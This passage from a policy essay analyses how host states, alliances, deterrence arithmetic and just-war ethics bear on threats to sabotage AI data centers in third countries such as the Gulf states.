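Before B considers force, it should send H evidence identifying the site and the customer, and ask H to stop the particular workload that worries B. H can act much more easily on "stop this account from directing drones" than on "close the American data center".

H can then order the operator to preserve its records and explain what the account does. If the complaint seems well founded, H can use its licensing powers to make the operator suspend the account. If the operator refuses, H can bar its staff from the site or, as a last resort, disconnect the electricity. H should tell B what it has done and might let a neutral expert confirm it. If H refuses to act, B can go to the Security Council or use lawful pressure short of force.

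The UAE would be in a strong position to cut power to a large site. The National reports that state-backed bodies plan the country's power generation, transmission and much of the demand together, and that companies cannot yet sign their own contracts with power producers. Two of those bodies are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centers. But cutting the power would stop service to every customer in the building, including any hospital, once the backup generators ran out of fuel. OpenAI and Oracle, as the operators, could instead stop a single job.

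H's larger difficulty is that it knows little about the jobs a data center runs. An electricity meter shows that a cluster is being heavily used, but not whether it is training a chatbot or analysing drone video. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would help the government estimate how much computing a site can do, but would not show what the computing is for.

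Governments can learn more if they control something the operator needs. The American export rule of November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says exporters must find out how the data center checks its customers, including how it checks who owns or controls them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data center withholds this information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company.

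H could make similar checks a condition of its own licences and ask about military customers too. It would still rely largely on what customers tell the operator. A defence contractor might rent servers for "image analysis" without mentioning the drones. Even an honest answer may not help much if the customer can move the job to another country as soon as H starts asking questions.

If B says "admit our inspectors or we will bomb the site" and H gives in, B cannot rely on H's consent, because Article 20 requires valid consent and coercion can invalidate it. Under the law of treaties, an agreement that B obtains by an unlawful threat of force is void. H may still close the data center itself, since that is its own act on its own territory, but B remains responsible for the threat. Ghalibaf's warning to the Gulf governments was such a threat if "enforcement" meant force.

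Economic pressure is harder to judge. The states that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration in 1969, but did not make it a ground for cancelling a treaty. The United States is also putting pressure on hosts, warning in its November rule that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). If the UAE stopped an American workload at Iran's request, it might fear for its chip supply, especially with G42's approval due to expire in April.

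What B may fairly demand of H depends on what H already owes it. In a war, B can insist that H stop live targeting from H's territory, because the law of neutrality probably requires H to do so anyway. In peacetime, H has no duty to stop a civilian training run and may refuse. B would have to persuade H, perhaps by offering to compensate it for the lost business or to accept the same limits on B's own training runs.

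## Do host states strengthen or weaken deterrence?

The answer depends on who is trying to deter whom. A wants to deter B from attacking the data center in H, while B threatens to attack it to deter A from finishing its model. If something about H would make an attack worse for B, A's servers are safer, but A also has less reason to take B's threat seriously. A host that protects the data center well therefore weakens MAIM, which works only if rivals can credibly threaten to sabotage a bid for AI dominance.

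### A numerical example

Suppose, for illustration, that B would gain 100 units of value from destroying the data center and lose 150 from retaliation. If the data center is in A, B expects A to retaliate with a probability of 0.5. B's expected gain from a strike is then 100 − (0.5 × 150) = 25, so striking is worthwhile for B.

Now suppose the company builds in H instead. A is probably less willing to fight over a company's building abroad than over an attack on its own territory, and it may need H to ask for help before it can lawfully use force. The probability that A retaliates falls to 0.3. But H has an ally that may also punish B, at a separate cost of 150 and with a probability of q. B's expected gain is now:

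100 − (0.3 × 150) − 150q = 55 − 150q

If H has no ally, q is zero and B gains 55 by striking in H, more than twice the 25 it would gain by striking in A. Building in H protects the data center better than building in A only if B's gain from striking in H, 55 − 150q, is less than 25, so q must exceed 0.2. B would lose by striking in H if q exceeded 55/150, or about 0.37.

| Probability that H's ally retaliates (q) | B's expected gain from a strike in H | Result |
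|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | Strike pays, and pays better than in A |
| 0.1 | 40 | Strike pays, and pays better than in A |
| 0.2 | 25 | Same as in A |
| 0.3 | 10 | Strike still pays, but less than in A |
| 0.4 | −5 | Strike does not pay |

At a q of 0.3, B would strike the data center in either country if it trusted these numbers. The data center is safer in H only in the sense that a small change in B's estimates could make B hold back.

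B's threat against A's project has the same threshold. If q is below 0.37, A should expect B to carry out the threat and may prefer to stop the training run. If q is higher, A can probably continue the run.

The example assumes that A and H's ally are different states. In the Gulf they are the same, because the United States is both the home of the cloud companies and the main protector of the host states. B then has only one retaliation to fear, and its expected gain is 100 − 150r, where r is the probability that the United States responds for either reason. A data center in the Gulf would be better protected than one in Virginia only if the United States were more likely to retaliate for an attack on the UAE than for an attack on itself, which is hard to believe.

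### What the numbers leave out

If B thinks A's model threatens its survival, it may value the strike at much more than 100, perhaps at 400. Even if H's ally were certain to retaliate, B would expect to gain 400 − 45 − 150 = 205. An alliance may therefore deter an attack meant to hurt A's economy but not the kind of attack that MAIM is about.

The example also assumes that the strike will succeed. If H's air defences halve the chance of success, the expected benefit falls to 50 and B's net gain to 5 − 150q. A chance of just over 3% that the ally retaliates would then make the strike unprofitable.

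B could also sabotage the project by secretly corrupting the training run. Suppose this is worth only 60 to B, because A may discover the damage and start again. If A has a 0.1 chance of identifying B and retaliating, and the ally never responds, B's expected gain is 60 − 15 = 45. At a q of 0.4, B would avoid the missile strike and choose sabotage instead. A guarantee against armed attack may therefore change B's method without protecting the project.

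Finally, the probabilities are B's guesses. H's ally may not have decided what it would do, and H may ask the ally not to retaliate because it fears a longer war. H may also fight back itself, which would add to the harm B expects from attacking.

### H may give in before A does

B can direct its threat at the host, H, instead of the company's home state, A. Suppose the finished model is worth 200 to A, hosting is worth 20 to H, and an attack would cost each of them 60. If the probability of an attack is s, A's expected gain from continuing is 200(1 − s) − 60s, so A should continue unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 77%. H's expected gain is 20(1 − s) − 60s, so H should stop hosting once it puts the chance above 25%.

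B might therefore get H to close the project by making a threat that A would ignore. Ghalibaf seems to have had something like this in mind in October, when he warned the region's governments and funds not to give AI companies money, land or energy.

The method works less well if hosting matters a lot to H. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute analysis, reports that Gulf officials describe AI as a top-priority national project that they will not suspend when security worsens. If hosting were worth 200 to H as well, H would be as hard to intimidate as A.

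### Allies, partners and neutrals

NATO members have the strongest formal guarantee. Under Article 5 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, they treat an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must help the member attacked, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force, so q is less than 1 even for NATO members.

Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty limits the guarantee to members' territory in Europe and North America, all of Turkey, members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and members' forces in and around this area. It therefore covers an American company's data center in Poland but not one in Bahrain, even though the United States is a member. An attack in Poland would also concern about 30 other governments, so the attacker would have to consider retaliation by states other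 than the United States.

The guarantee is less clear for the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead it to invoke Article 5, but that it would decide case by case. B could reasonably doubt that the allies would go to war over a spoiled training run.

Qatar has a different kind of American assurance, an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2025, three weeks after an Israeli air strike on Doha. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), commits the United States to regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as "a threat to the peace and security of the United States" and to respond with all lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary. It also requires the Pentagon to maintain joint contingency plans with Qatar.

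The order mentions critical infrastructure, which helps a data center operator, but does not define the term. The promise is otherwise weaker than NATO's because it is an executive order, not a treaty, and creates no rights enforceable against the United States. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president could easily reverse it. A data center may operate for decades, so its owner has to consider what several presidents might do.

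Iran attacked Qatar in 2026 despite the U.S. order guaranteeing its security. Joseph Farsakh's CSIS commentary *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that strikes on gas facilities at Ras Laffan halted liquefied natural gas production. The attack does not clearly show that the guarantee failed, because the United States was already bombing Iran, and a promise to retaliate adds little to deterrence once the retaliation has in effect begun. The order also covers only Qatar, whereas the damaged Amazon sites were in the UAE and Bahrain.

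Farsakh asks whether alignment with the United States protected the Gulf states or made them targets. He points out that the UAE, which had gone furthest by recognising Israel and working with its security services, suffered more than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had been more cautious. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* makes a similar argument about chips. To get American export approvals, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei, and Iran later put G42 on its target list. Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf.

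The pattern fits the view that alignment makes a host a target, but does not prove it. The UAE is also close to Iran and has many American companies and bases, so Iran might have attacked it heavily anyway. Both articles claim, in almost the same words, that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the American campaign, but neither shows that the damaged buildings were doing so. Still, the argument points to a flaw in the numerical example, which treats the alliance only as a reason for B not to strike, when an alliance can also give B more reason to strike.

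A neutral host has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Switzerland has armed forces, but it belongs to neither NATO nor the European Union, so no ally has promised to defend it. Ireland is also outside NATO, but as an EU member it can invoke the mutual assistance clause in the EU treaty, although the clause allows for some members' neutrality. For Switzerland q is close to zero, and for Ireland it is probably low.

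Neutrality might protect a data center by making B less interested in attacking it. If H bars A's armed forces from using the data center and lets B verify this, the strike might be worth only 40 to B. B would then expect to lose 5 by attacking, even though H has no ally. But B may fear the model itself. A ban on military customers would not then reassure B, and H would have to let inspectors check what the company was training.

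### American missiles in Turkey

The United States put 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, a NATO ally, in the early 1960s. They stood above ground and needed fuelling before launch, so the Soviet Union could hope to destroy them by striking first. Data centers are also valuable, visible and easy to damage.

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers feared that if they bombed Cuba, the Soviet Union would attack the American missiles in Turkey and NATO would have to respond. On 27 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that they would be gone within months. The United States removed them by April 1963.

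Turkey's membership of NATO may have helped to deter a Soviet attack, since Moscow had to expect a wider war. But the American missiles in Turkey also gave Moscow leverage over Washington, which had to consider that the Soviets might retaliate against Turkey for American actions in Cuba. The two superpowers settled the matter secretly, without consulting the Turkish government, which valued the missiles as a sign of American commitment.

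A might likewise give up the data center in a bargain with B, leaving H with an empty campus and a large electricity contract. This is more likely if A has equivalent data centers at home, just as the United States could give up the Jupiters more easily because its new Polaris submarines could cover the same targets. But a data center is commercial property, so A's government would have to deal with a company that has its own contracts with H.

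### What MAIM says about location

The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, advises states to build large AI data centers in remote areas. The idea comes from Cold War planners who kept missile silos away from cities so that an attack on the silos would kill fewer people. The chapter does not discuss data centers in third countries.

Remote siting fits their wider argument because it makes B's threat more credible. If a strike kills fewer people, A will probably be less inclined to retaliate. In the example, reducing A's probability of retaliating at home from 0.5 to 0.4 raises B's expected gain from 25 to 40. Moving the data center to an ally's territory could make the threat less credible by adding another state that might retaliate.

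A data center away from homes can still be close to other targets. The Stargate UAE campus is in the desert, but the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base came under attack during the war, according to Reuters.

Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states not to fortify large AI projects. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They doubt fortification would work anyway. They estimate that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and that it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

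A host state's own enemies complicate this advice. The UAE has good reason to protect its data centers from Iranian drones, but a buried or heavily defended cluster there could look to China like an attempt to shield an American bid for AI dominance. An agreement between the United States and China not to fortify their projects would not bind the UAE, and American companies could benefit from defenses the UAE built for other reasons.

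### Thresholds and escalation

Barnett and Scher doubt that a system of mutual sabotage would be stable, because it depends on rivals being able to observe and interfere with one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival states spy on the project and sabotage it. They also say that thinking about this scenario is at an early stage.

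Putting the data center in a third country makes that balance harder to achieve. H, the operator and A's export authorities all influence the data center's security, and none of them has an obvious reason to leave it open to B's spies. If the company trains part of the model in H and the rest at home, B may also misjudge how far the work has progressed, and so strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

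B must also decide when a project has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no neat technical solution. Suppose B says it will act if A's model begins to do AI research without human help. H's officials may see only how much electricity the company uses. H's ally may know even less, but would have to decide whether B had attacked a peaceful host or stopped a reckless project. If the ally shared B's fears, it might refuse to retaliate.

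When only two states are involved, B has to make its ladder of escalation clear only to A. With a host state, H, and an alliance, several governments have to interpret B's actions. B might intend a cyberattack on the cooling system as a measured warning, while H sees the resulting fire as an armed attack and calls on its allies. The extra states make B more cautious before the first attack, but they make the conflict harder to contain afterwards. This seems to be the most serious objection to relying on alliances to protect AI projects.

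### What did Iran want from the strikes?

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, gives three possible motives for Iran's March attacks: to impose economic costs, to damage or learn about military capabilities, or to disrupt daily life in the Gulf. Iran may have had more than one of these motives.

The economic motive fits the other evidence best. RUSI argues that the attacks damaged the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, used up their air defences, and put pressure on American technology companies that matter to the US stock market. It links these effects to Iran's aim of re-establishing deterrence.

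The military motive is weaker. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew of any military work at these sites, so Iran could not have counted on doing military damage.

If the economic explanation is right, Iran wanted to harm the host states as well as the United States. An attack on a data center in Virginia would not have damaged the UAE's reputation. Placing a data center in a host state can therefore make it a more attractive target, even if it also brings the protection of the host's ally. In the example, suppose the harm to H is worth another 30 to B, which raises the value of the strike to 130. The probability that H's ally retaliates would then have to be above 0.57, instead of 0.37, to make the strike unprofitable.

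Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to Reuters. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, noted that Iran had not carried out the threat.

The public record does not show why Iran did not attack the campus. American deterrence may have worked, but a ceasefire also began only days after the video appeared. Iran may also have thought that an unfinished campus was not worth the missiles, doubted that they could get through the air defences, or decided that the threat was more useful if the campus stayed intact as a future target.

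### Dispersal and hardening

The UAE has responded by trying to make an attack less effective, as well as relying on others to punish one. Its plan includes dispersing the rest of its AI campus and putting some of it underground. Reuters reported that officials were also considering electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling equipment. The plan was not final in September, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

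Dispersal works well against a small attack. If the company divides the data center in the example into five equal sites, destroying one is worth only 20 to B. B's expected loss from A's retaliation is 45, so B loses by striking one site even if H has no ally. But if B can hit all five at once and suffers retaliation only once, the strike is again worth 100. Iran damaged Amazon sites in two countries on the same day in March, so simultaneous attacks are a realistic concern.

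The first phase of the campus, which will cost about $30 billion, is to stay on one site. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, has pointed out that the UAE cannot move buildings it has already put up. Dispersal therefore protects the cluster most likely to matter to AI deterrence less than it protects later buildings.

Most data centers have fences, cameras and guards to keep out spies and saboteurs, but Kahn reports that they have little protection against air attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Financial Times that an attacker could take a data center fully offline by destroying some of its chillers. Hardening the server buildings with thicker walls would not protect the chillers, which are outdoors because they have to release heat.

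Soliman is more optimistic because Gulf air defences performed well. He reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and that 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something. If none of the others missed, the defences stopped about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones.

Those rates are less reassuring for a single large target. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has a 64% chance of at least one hit. With 45 drones, the chance is about 90%. One hit may not disable a gigawatt campus, but the drones are cheap. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), an interviewee asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. At that price, 45 drones would cost $225,000.

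EnterpriseAM lists protections ranging from nets and jammers to more expensive missile-defence systems or underground construction. Operators can also store spare parts to repair damage quickly. Soliman suggests matching the protection to the site's function, since a 50-megawatt data center for local businesses does not need the same defences as a 5-gigawatt cluster that trains frontier models. The cost of the best protection uses up some of the savings that brought companies to the Gulf.

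### Insurance and investment

B may be able to discourage a project by raising its insurance costs, without attacking it. Suppose insurers think that a $20 billion data center has a 1% chance of total destruction each year. They would need to charge at least $200 million a year to cover that risk. If B's threats persuade them that the chance is 3%, the minimum charge rises to $600 million a year, which adds $4 billion to the project's costs over ten years.

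EnterpriseAM reports that insurance costs in the Gulf have risen sharply since the war began, and Responsible Statecraft says that investors now also demand higher returns. Neither gives a figure, so it is unclear whether the increases are large enough to change a company's decision. Gulf governments can also absorb some of the risk. According to Soliman, Gulf states provide the capital for many of the projects, which leaves American cloud companies with less to lose.

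Construction has mostly continued. In late October, EnterpriseAM found no broad stoppages on more than $100 billion of major AI projects, though some had been delayed, partly because the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Humain was still planning more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, according to the Al-Eqtisadiah newspaper report *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The investment firm Brookfield kept its $20 billion partnership in Qatar.

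Some companies also appear hesitant. Pure DC, a British operator, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion and other Middle Eastern projects, according to Responsible Statecraft. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centers in the region, told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about new commitments. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment in September, but only $2 billion of it was new.

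Existing projects are poor evidence of how companies see the risk, because a company that has signed contracts and begun building may finish a data center that it would not start today. New commitments would be more informative, but the large American companies have said little about them.

### Should companies keep building in the Gulf?

Before the war, Winter-Levy opposed heavy American reliance on Gulf data centers because it would make the United States depend on other countries for something critical to its economy and security. The attacks strengthened his case. He describes data centers as large, soft targets that anyone can find on Google Maps, and thinks the cost of protecting them makes the economics of building in the Gulf more uncertain. He would put the most critical clusters in the United States or in close allies such as NATO members.

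In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) argues that the Gulf's main advantages have survived the war. Its governments have patient capital, its energy is cheap, and it is near large markets. He writes that a user in South Asia can get a response from a Gulf data center in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. He also rejects the claim that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory, citing Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion.

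The Taiwanese comparison is weaker than it looks, because China has threatened Taiwan's factories but has not bombed them. Soliman's point about response times is stronger, but it applies to models answering users' questions. A company training a model can wait an extra tenth of a second for data, so it has much less need to be near Mumbai.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Winter-Levy does not object to every large data center in the Gulf, and Soliman's best argument is about serving regional customers. A company could serve those customers from several Gulf sites and train its most important models in a country with stronger defenses. It would give up some of the cheap energy and capital that make the Gulf attractive for training, but an attack would be less likely to destroy something the company could not replace.

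### Why one war cannot settle the question

Successful deterrence is difficult to observe because it leaves no attack to study. If Iran's threats led a company to quietly drop a plan for a data center in Bahrain, outsiders may never learn that they worked. If Iran decided not to strike Stargate UAE because it feared American retaliation, that decision would also be secret.

The events of 2026 also included both threats and actual attacks, which makes their effects hard to separate. Pure DC may have paused its plans because of Iran's warnings, the damage at Amazon's sites, higher insurance costs or the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A peacetime threat against one training project would show the effect of threats much more clearly, but there has been no public case of one in the Gulf.

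There are too few cases to isolate the effect of an American guarantee on whether Iran attacks a host state. Qatar had a written guarantee and the UAE did not, and Iran attacked both. But the two countries also differed in their relations with Iran and Israel, in the targets on their territory and in how easily Iran could reach them. The United States was also fighting Iran throughout, which makes the effect of its guarantee even harder to isolate.

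Better evidence could come from records of decisions. A company's board minutes could show whether it cancelled a site because of a threat, and Iranian military records could show why commanders targeted Amazon's buildings and not Stargate. Insurers' prices before and after particular threats would also help, if the effects of the threats could be separated from those of the fighting. Until such evidence appears, the continued building in the Gulf shows only that Iran's threats have not stopped these projects, most of which already had funding and government support.

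## Are the host's people being used as hostages?

During the Cold War the nuclear powers deterred each other by threatening cities, and a nuclear war would also have killed people in countries outside the conflict. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a nation that expects its own retaliation to kill many millions of civilians in the attacking country and elsewhere. The retaliation might also put enough fallout and dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race.

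People who live near a data center in H face a similar but much smaller danger. B threatens the building to influence A, and these residents may suffer if B carries out the threat.

### Neutral states and nuclear fallout

In the 1996 nuclear weapons proceedings, the International Court of Justice quoted a statement by Nauru, a Pacific island state, arguing that neutrality protects a state against damage from a weapon that explodes in a belligerent's territory, just as it protects against invading troops. Some concluded that neutrality therefore rules out any weapon whose effects cannot be contained within the warring states.

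The Court did not say whether fallout over a neutral state would breach neutrality. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. The Court could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* goes further into the danger to neutral states, which it covers in an appendix.

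Little of Nauru's complaint applies to a conventional missile strike on a data hall in Abu Dhabi, which would leave no fallout over the Pacific. But the host's people are closer to the danger than most Cold War neutrals were, because the target is in their own country. The Swiss, for example, were downwind of targets in other countries.

### Hostages and bystanders

In this section, a hostage is someone whose suffering, or the fear of it, makes a threat work. A bystander is someone the threatener expects to harm but whose harm adds nothing to the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the inhabitants of Moscow and New York were hostages. The Swiss were bystanders, because no Soviet leader held back from attacking the United States for fear of harm to Zurich.

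The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Drivers would be very careful, but the method would still be wrong because it uses the babies as a means of restraining the drivers. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, answers that the babies would suffer from the first day, like the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains in the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. People under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, are what Walzer calls "hostages who lead normal lives".

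Walzer still thinks the threat is immoral, because a government that makes it is prepared to carry it out. He quotes Ramsey in agreement: "Whatever is wrong to do is wrong to threaten". He compares the threat to a police force's promise to kill the family and friends of every murderer. Even if the promise worked so well that the police never killed anyone, nobody would admire them for making it.

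His point about normal lives is less reassuring in the Gulf, where Iran has already carried out some of its threats.

### Intended and foreseen harm

The distinction between hostages and bystanders comes from an older idea, the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a standard version has four conditions:

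- The act itself is good or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The usual example has two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other destroys a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians next door. The doctrine forbids the first raid and may permit the second.

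Walzer adds that good intentions are not enough, and that the second pilot must also try to reduce the harm, even at some risk to himself. In one of his examples, Britain wanted in 1943 to stop the Vemork plant in occupied Norway from making heavy water for Germany's atomic research, which it feared would lead to a bomb. British and Norwegian officials chose a commando raid over bombing because it was less likely to hurt civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died, but a second team destroyed the plant without losing anyone. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American aircraft bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks double effect justifies the bombing, but would not have justified it before a commando raid had been tried.

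By the same reasoning, B should not fire a missile at a cluster in H if it could stop the training run in a way that endangers fewer people, even if that is riskier for B's own agents.

### Two threats

Suppose B threatens to disable the training cluster in H unless A stops the project. H's people are bystanders, because even if B could guarantee that none of them would be hurt, A would still lose the cluster and so would have just as much reason to take the threat seriously.

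Suppose B tells H that it will damage H's economy until H expels the foreign firms. B plans to knock out payment systems, close ports and frighten away investors, and it may hope to do so without killing anyone. B is still using the population as leverage, because H's government would have much less reason to give in if nobody in H suffered.

In the earlier example of H's bargaining position, hosting was worth 20 to H and it would lose 60 in an attack, so it should close the site once it put the chance of an attack above 25%. Suppose 50 of the 60 is harm to residents and 10 is damage to the state's finances. If H could protect its residents completely, its expected gain from hosting would be 20(1 − s) − 10s, where s is the chance of an attack, and it could keep hosting until s reached about 67%. Most of B's influence over H therefore comes from the threat to residents. A's limit of 77% would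 stay the same if A cares only about the cluster.

The residents are bystanders if B threatens the cluster with a missile because it wants the cluster destroyed. They are hostages if B makes the threat with the same missile but chose this cluster because it shares a power plant with a city, and expects H to close the cluster for fear of a blackout.

Most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues describe under MAIM target the AI project itself, and their advice to build data centers away from cities makes sense only if the threat doesn't depend on killing civilians. But they also write that states could deter a project long before it goes online by threatening assets unrelated to AI. If those assets are a host country's ports or banks, the threat uses the country's people as hostages.

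Iran's conduct is harder to classify. RUSI notes that the March outages had the psychological effect of making the war feel closer to people in the Gulf. If Iran wanted that effect to pressure their governments, it used them as hostages. If it wanted only to find or damage military computing, they were bystanders, though Iran may still have wronged them by taking too little care. Ghalibaf's October warning is also ambiguous, because "enforcement" could mean action against the companies' property or against the wider economy.

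### Does the distinction hold up?

B might deny that it intends anyone to suffer, saying that it needs only the payment system to fail and the government to worry, and that the unpaid wages are a regrettable side effect. Philosophers have long known this problem from the case of the terror bomber, who could say that he does not need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until their government surrenders. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if intentions are this narrow, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

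In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to repair the doctrine of double effect by asking whether the agent deliberately involves people in a plan that will harm them, whether or not the agent wants the harm itself. On this view, the wrong lies in presuming that other people are available for one's purposes. B's threat to H's economy fails this test because B disrupts residents' lives in order to move their government. Quinn does not forbid such acts absolutely, but he requires a greater benefit to justify them than he does for harm caused as a side effect.

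McMahan criticises this repair too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an objection from Shelly Kagan. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. He uses his own body as a shield, and most people think he acts well. Anyone who pushed him onto it would also be using his body as a shield. The moral difference seems to be the soldier's consent, so Quinn's test cannot fully explain these cases. The objection does not help B much, since H's residents have not volunteered.

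Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, challenges the doctrine more directly, criticising its ban on intending harm and considering cases in which even terror-bombing would be permissible. If she is right, B's threat could be permissible even if it uses H's people as hostages. A blunter objection is that a shopkeeper who loses his business has lost it whatever B intended.

The best reply to the shopkeeper is that B's plan affects how much he is likely to lose. A state whose only target is the cluster has no reason to object if H moves its hospital records to another building. A state that relies on public suffering loses some leverage when H protects the public, so it has a reason to prevent the move or find a more painful target. H could test B's intentions by offering to move the records and seeing how B responds.

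Economic sanctions are a more awkward comparison. If B stopped buying H's oil until H expelled the firms, it would also hurt residents to influence their government, and many people would accept that. Walzer thinks outside states had a moral duty to impose economic sanctions on Italy during its war in Ethiopia in the 1930s. So using a population as leverage is not always wrong. But Italy was an aggressor, and H has attacked nobody. A state that stops trading also withdraws only its own business, while a state that bombs a payment system destroys other people's property.

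A closer comparison is a siege, in which the attacker expects the suffering of ordinary inhabitants to force their leaders to surrender. Walzer says that double effect cannot justify the inhabitants' deaths, since the besieger intends them. The economic harm B threatens is much milder than starvation, but B also expects the suffering of ordinary people to make their leaders give in.

### Counting on the side effects

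Ramsey thought he had found a form of nuclear deterrence that took no hostages. The United States would aim only at military targets, and the enemy would be deterred by the enormous number of civilians who would die nearby. Since nobody would aim at these civilians, Ramsey considered their deaths collateral.

Walzer replies that Ramsey's strategy depends too heavily on deaths he supposedly does not intend. If the collateral damage were small, the strategy would not work. A planner who needs that damage has to accept responsibility for it.

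B could make the same mistake with a data center. It might announce that it will strike only the cluster, then remind H that the local hospital uses the same substation. If B expects the danger to patients to make H give in, it cannot excuse that danger by saying that it is aiming only at the cluster.

A government that believes advanced AI could kill everyone may say that it has no choice. Walzer accepts a similar argument for nuclear deterrence, which he considers immoral but perhaps necessary for now, because a state has no other defence against a nuclear enemy. Kavka's version applies only if a state probably cannot prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence without conditionally intending to harm innocent people. B rarely meets that condition when it threatens H's economy, because it could threaten or sabotage the cluster instead. B's belief about the danger of AI might strengthen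 the case for threatening the cluster, but it does not explain why B needs to threaten the economy.

### How the harm reaches residents

The Gulf attacks provide some evidence about how damage to a data center affects people outside it.

| Path of harm | What the Gulf record shows | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and fire | A fire at a UAE site; structural and water damage | How many technicians or firefighters would die in a strike on an occupied hall |
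| Power and cooling | Amazon's sites lost power | Blackouts or water shortages in a nearby city |
| Payments and work | Outages at banks, payment firms and Careem | How much income residents lost |
| Hospitals | No documented case in these sources of harm to a patient | Missing records, wrong medication, cancelled operations |
| Wider war | Iran was already attacking the host states | A peacetime strike on one data center that draws H into a war |

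The payment outages are the best-documented harm to the public. A failed banking app may inconvenience a salaried customer for a day or two, but a driver who finds work through the Careem app may lose a day's earnings when it fails. Nobody seems to have measured such losses.

SMEX warns that hospitals could lose access to patient records, possibly with fatal results, and that schools could lose online exams, but it says the full effect on everyday life is difficult to assess. One reason, according to RUSI, is that most governments do not know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud sites. The lack of a documented death is therefore weak evidence that no patient came to harm. For the same reason, B could not reliably predict the harm.

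The MAIM escalation ladder includes attacks on nearby power plants, which may be the greatest danger to the host's people. Many Gulf power plants also desalinate seawater, so a serious attack on one could leave people without both air conditioning and drinking water. An attack on a plant that supplies only the data center would put far fewer people at risk.

A wider war could do more harm than all the other paths combined. The Gulf case cannot show how likely this is, because the war there began before the strikes on data centers. UNIDIR points out that a belligerent may feel compelled to strike computing infrastructure far from the fighting, including in neutral states, because its enemy's cloud is spread across many countries. Each such strike could draw another country's people into the war.

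### Do residents share liability because their state profits?

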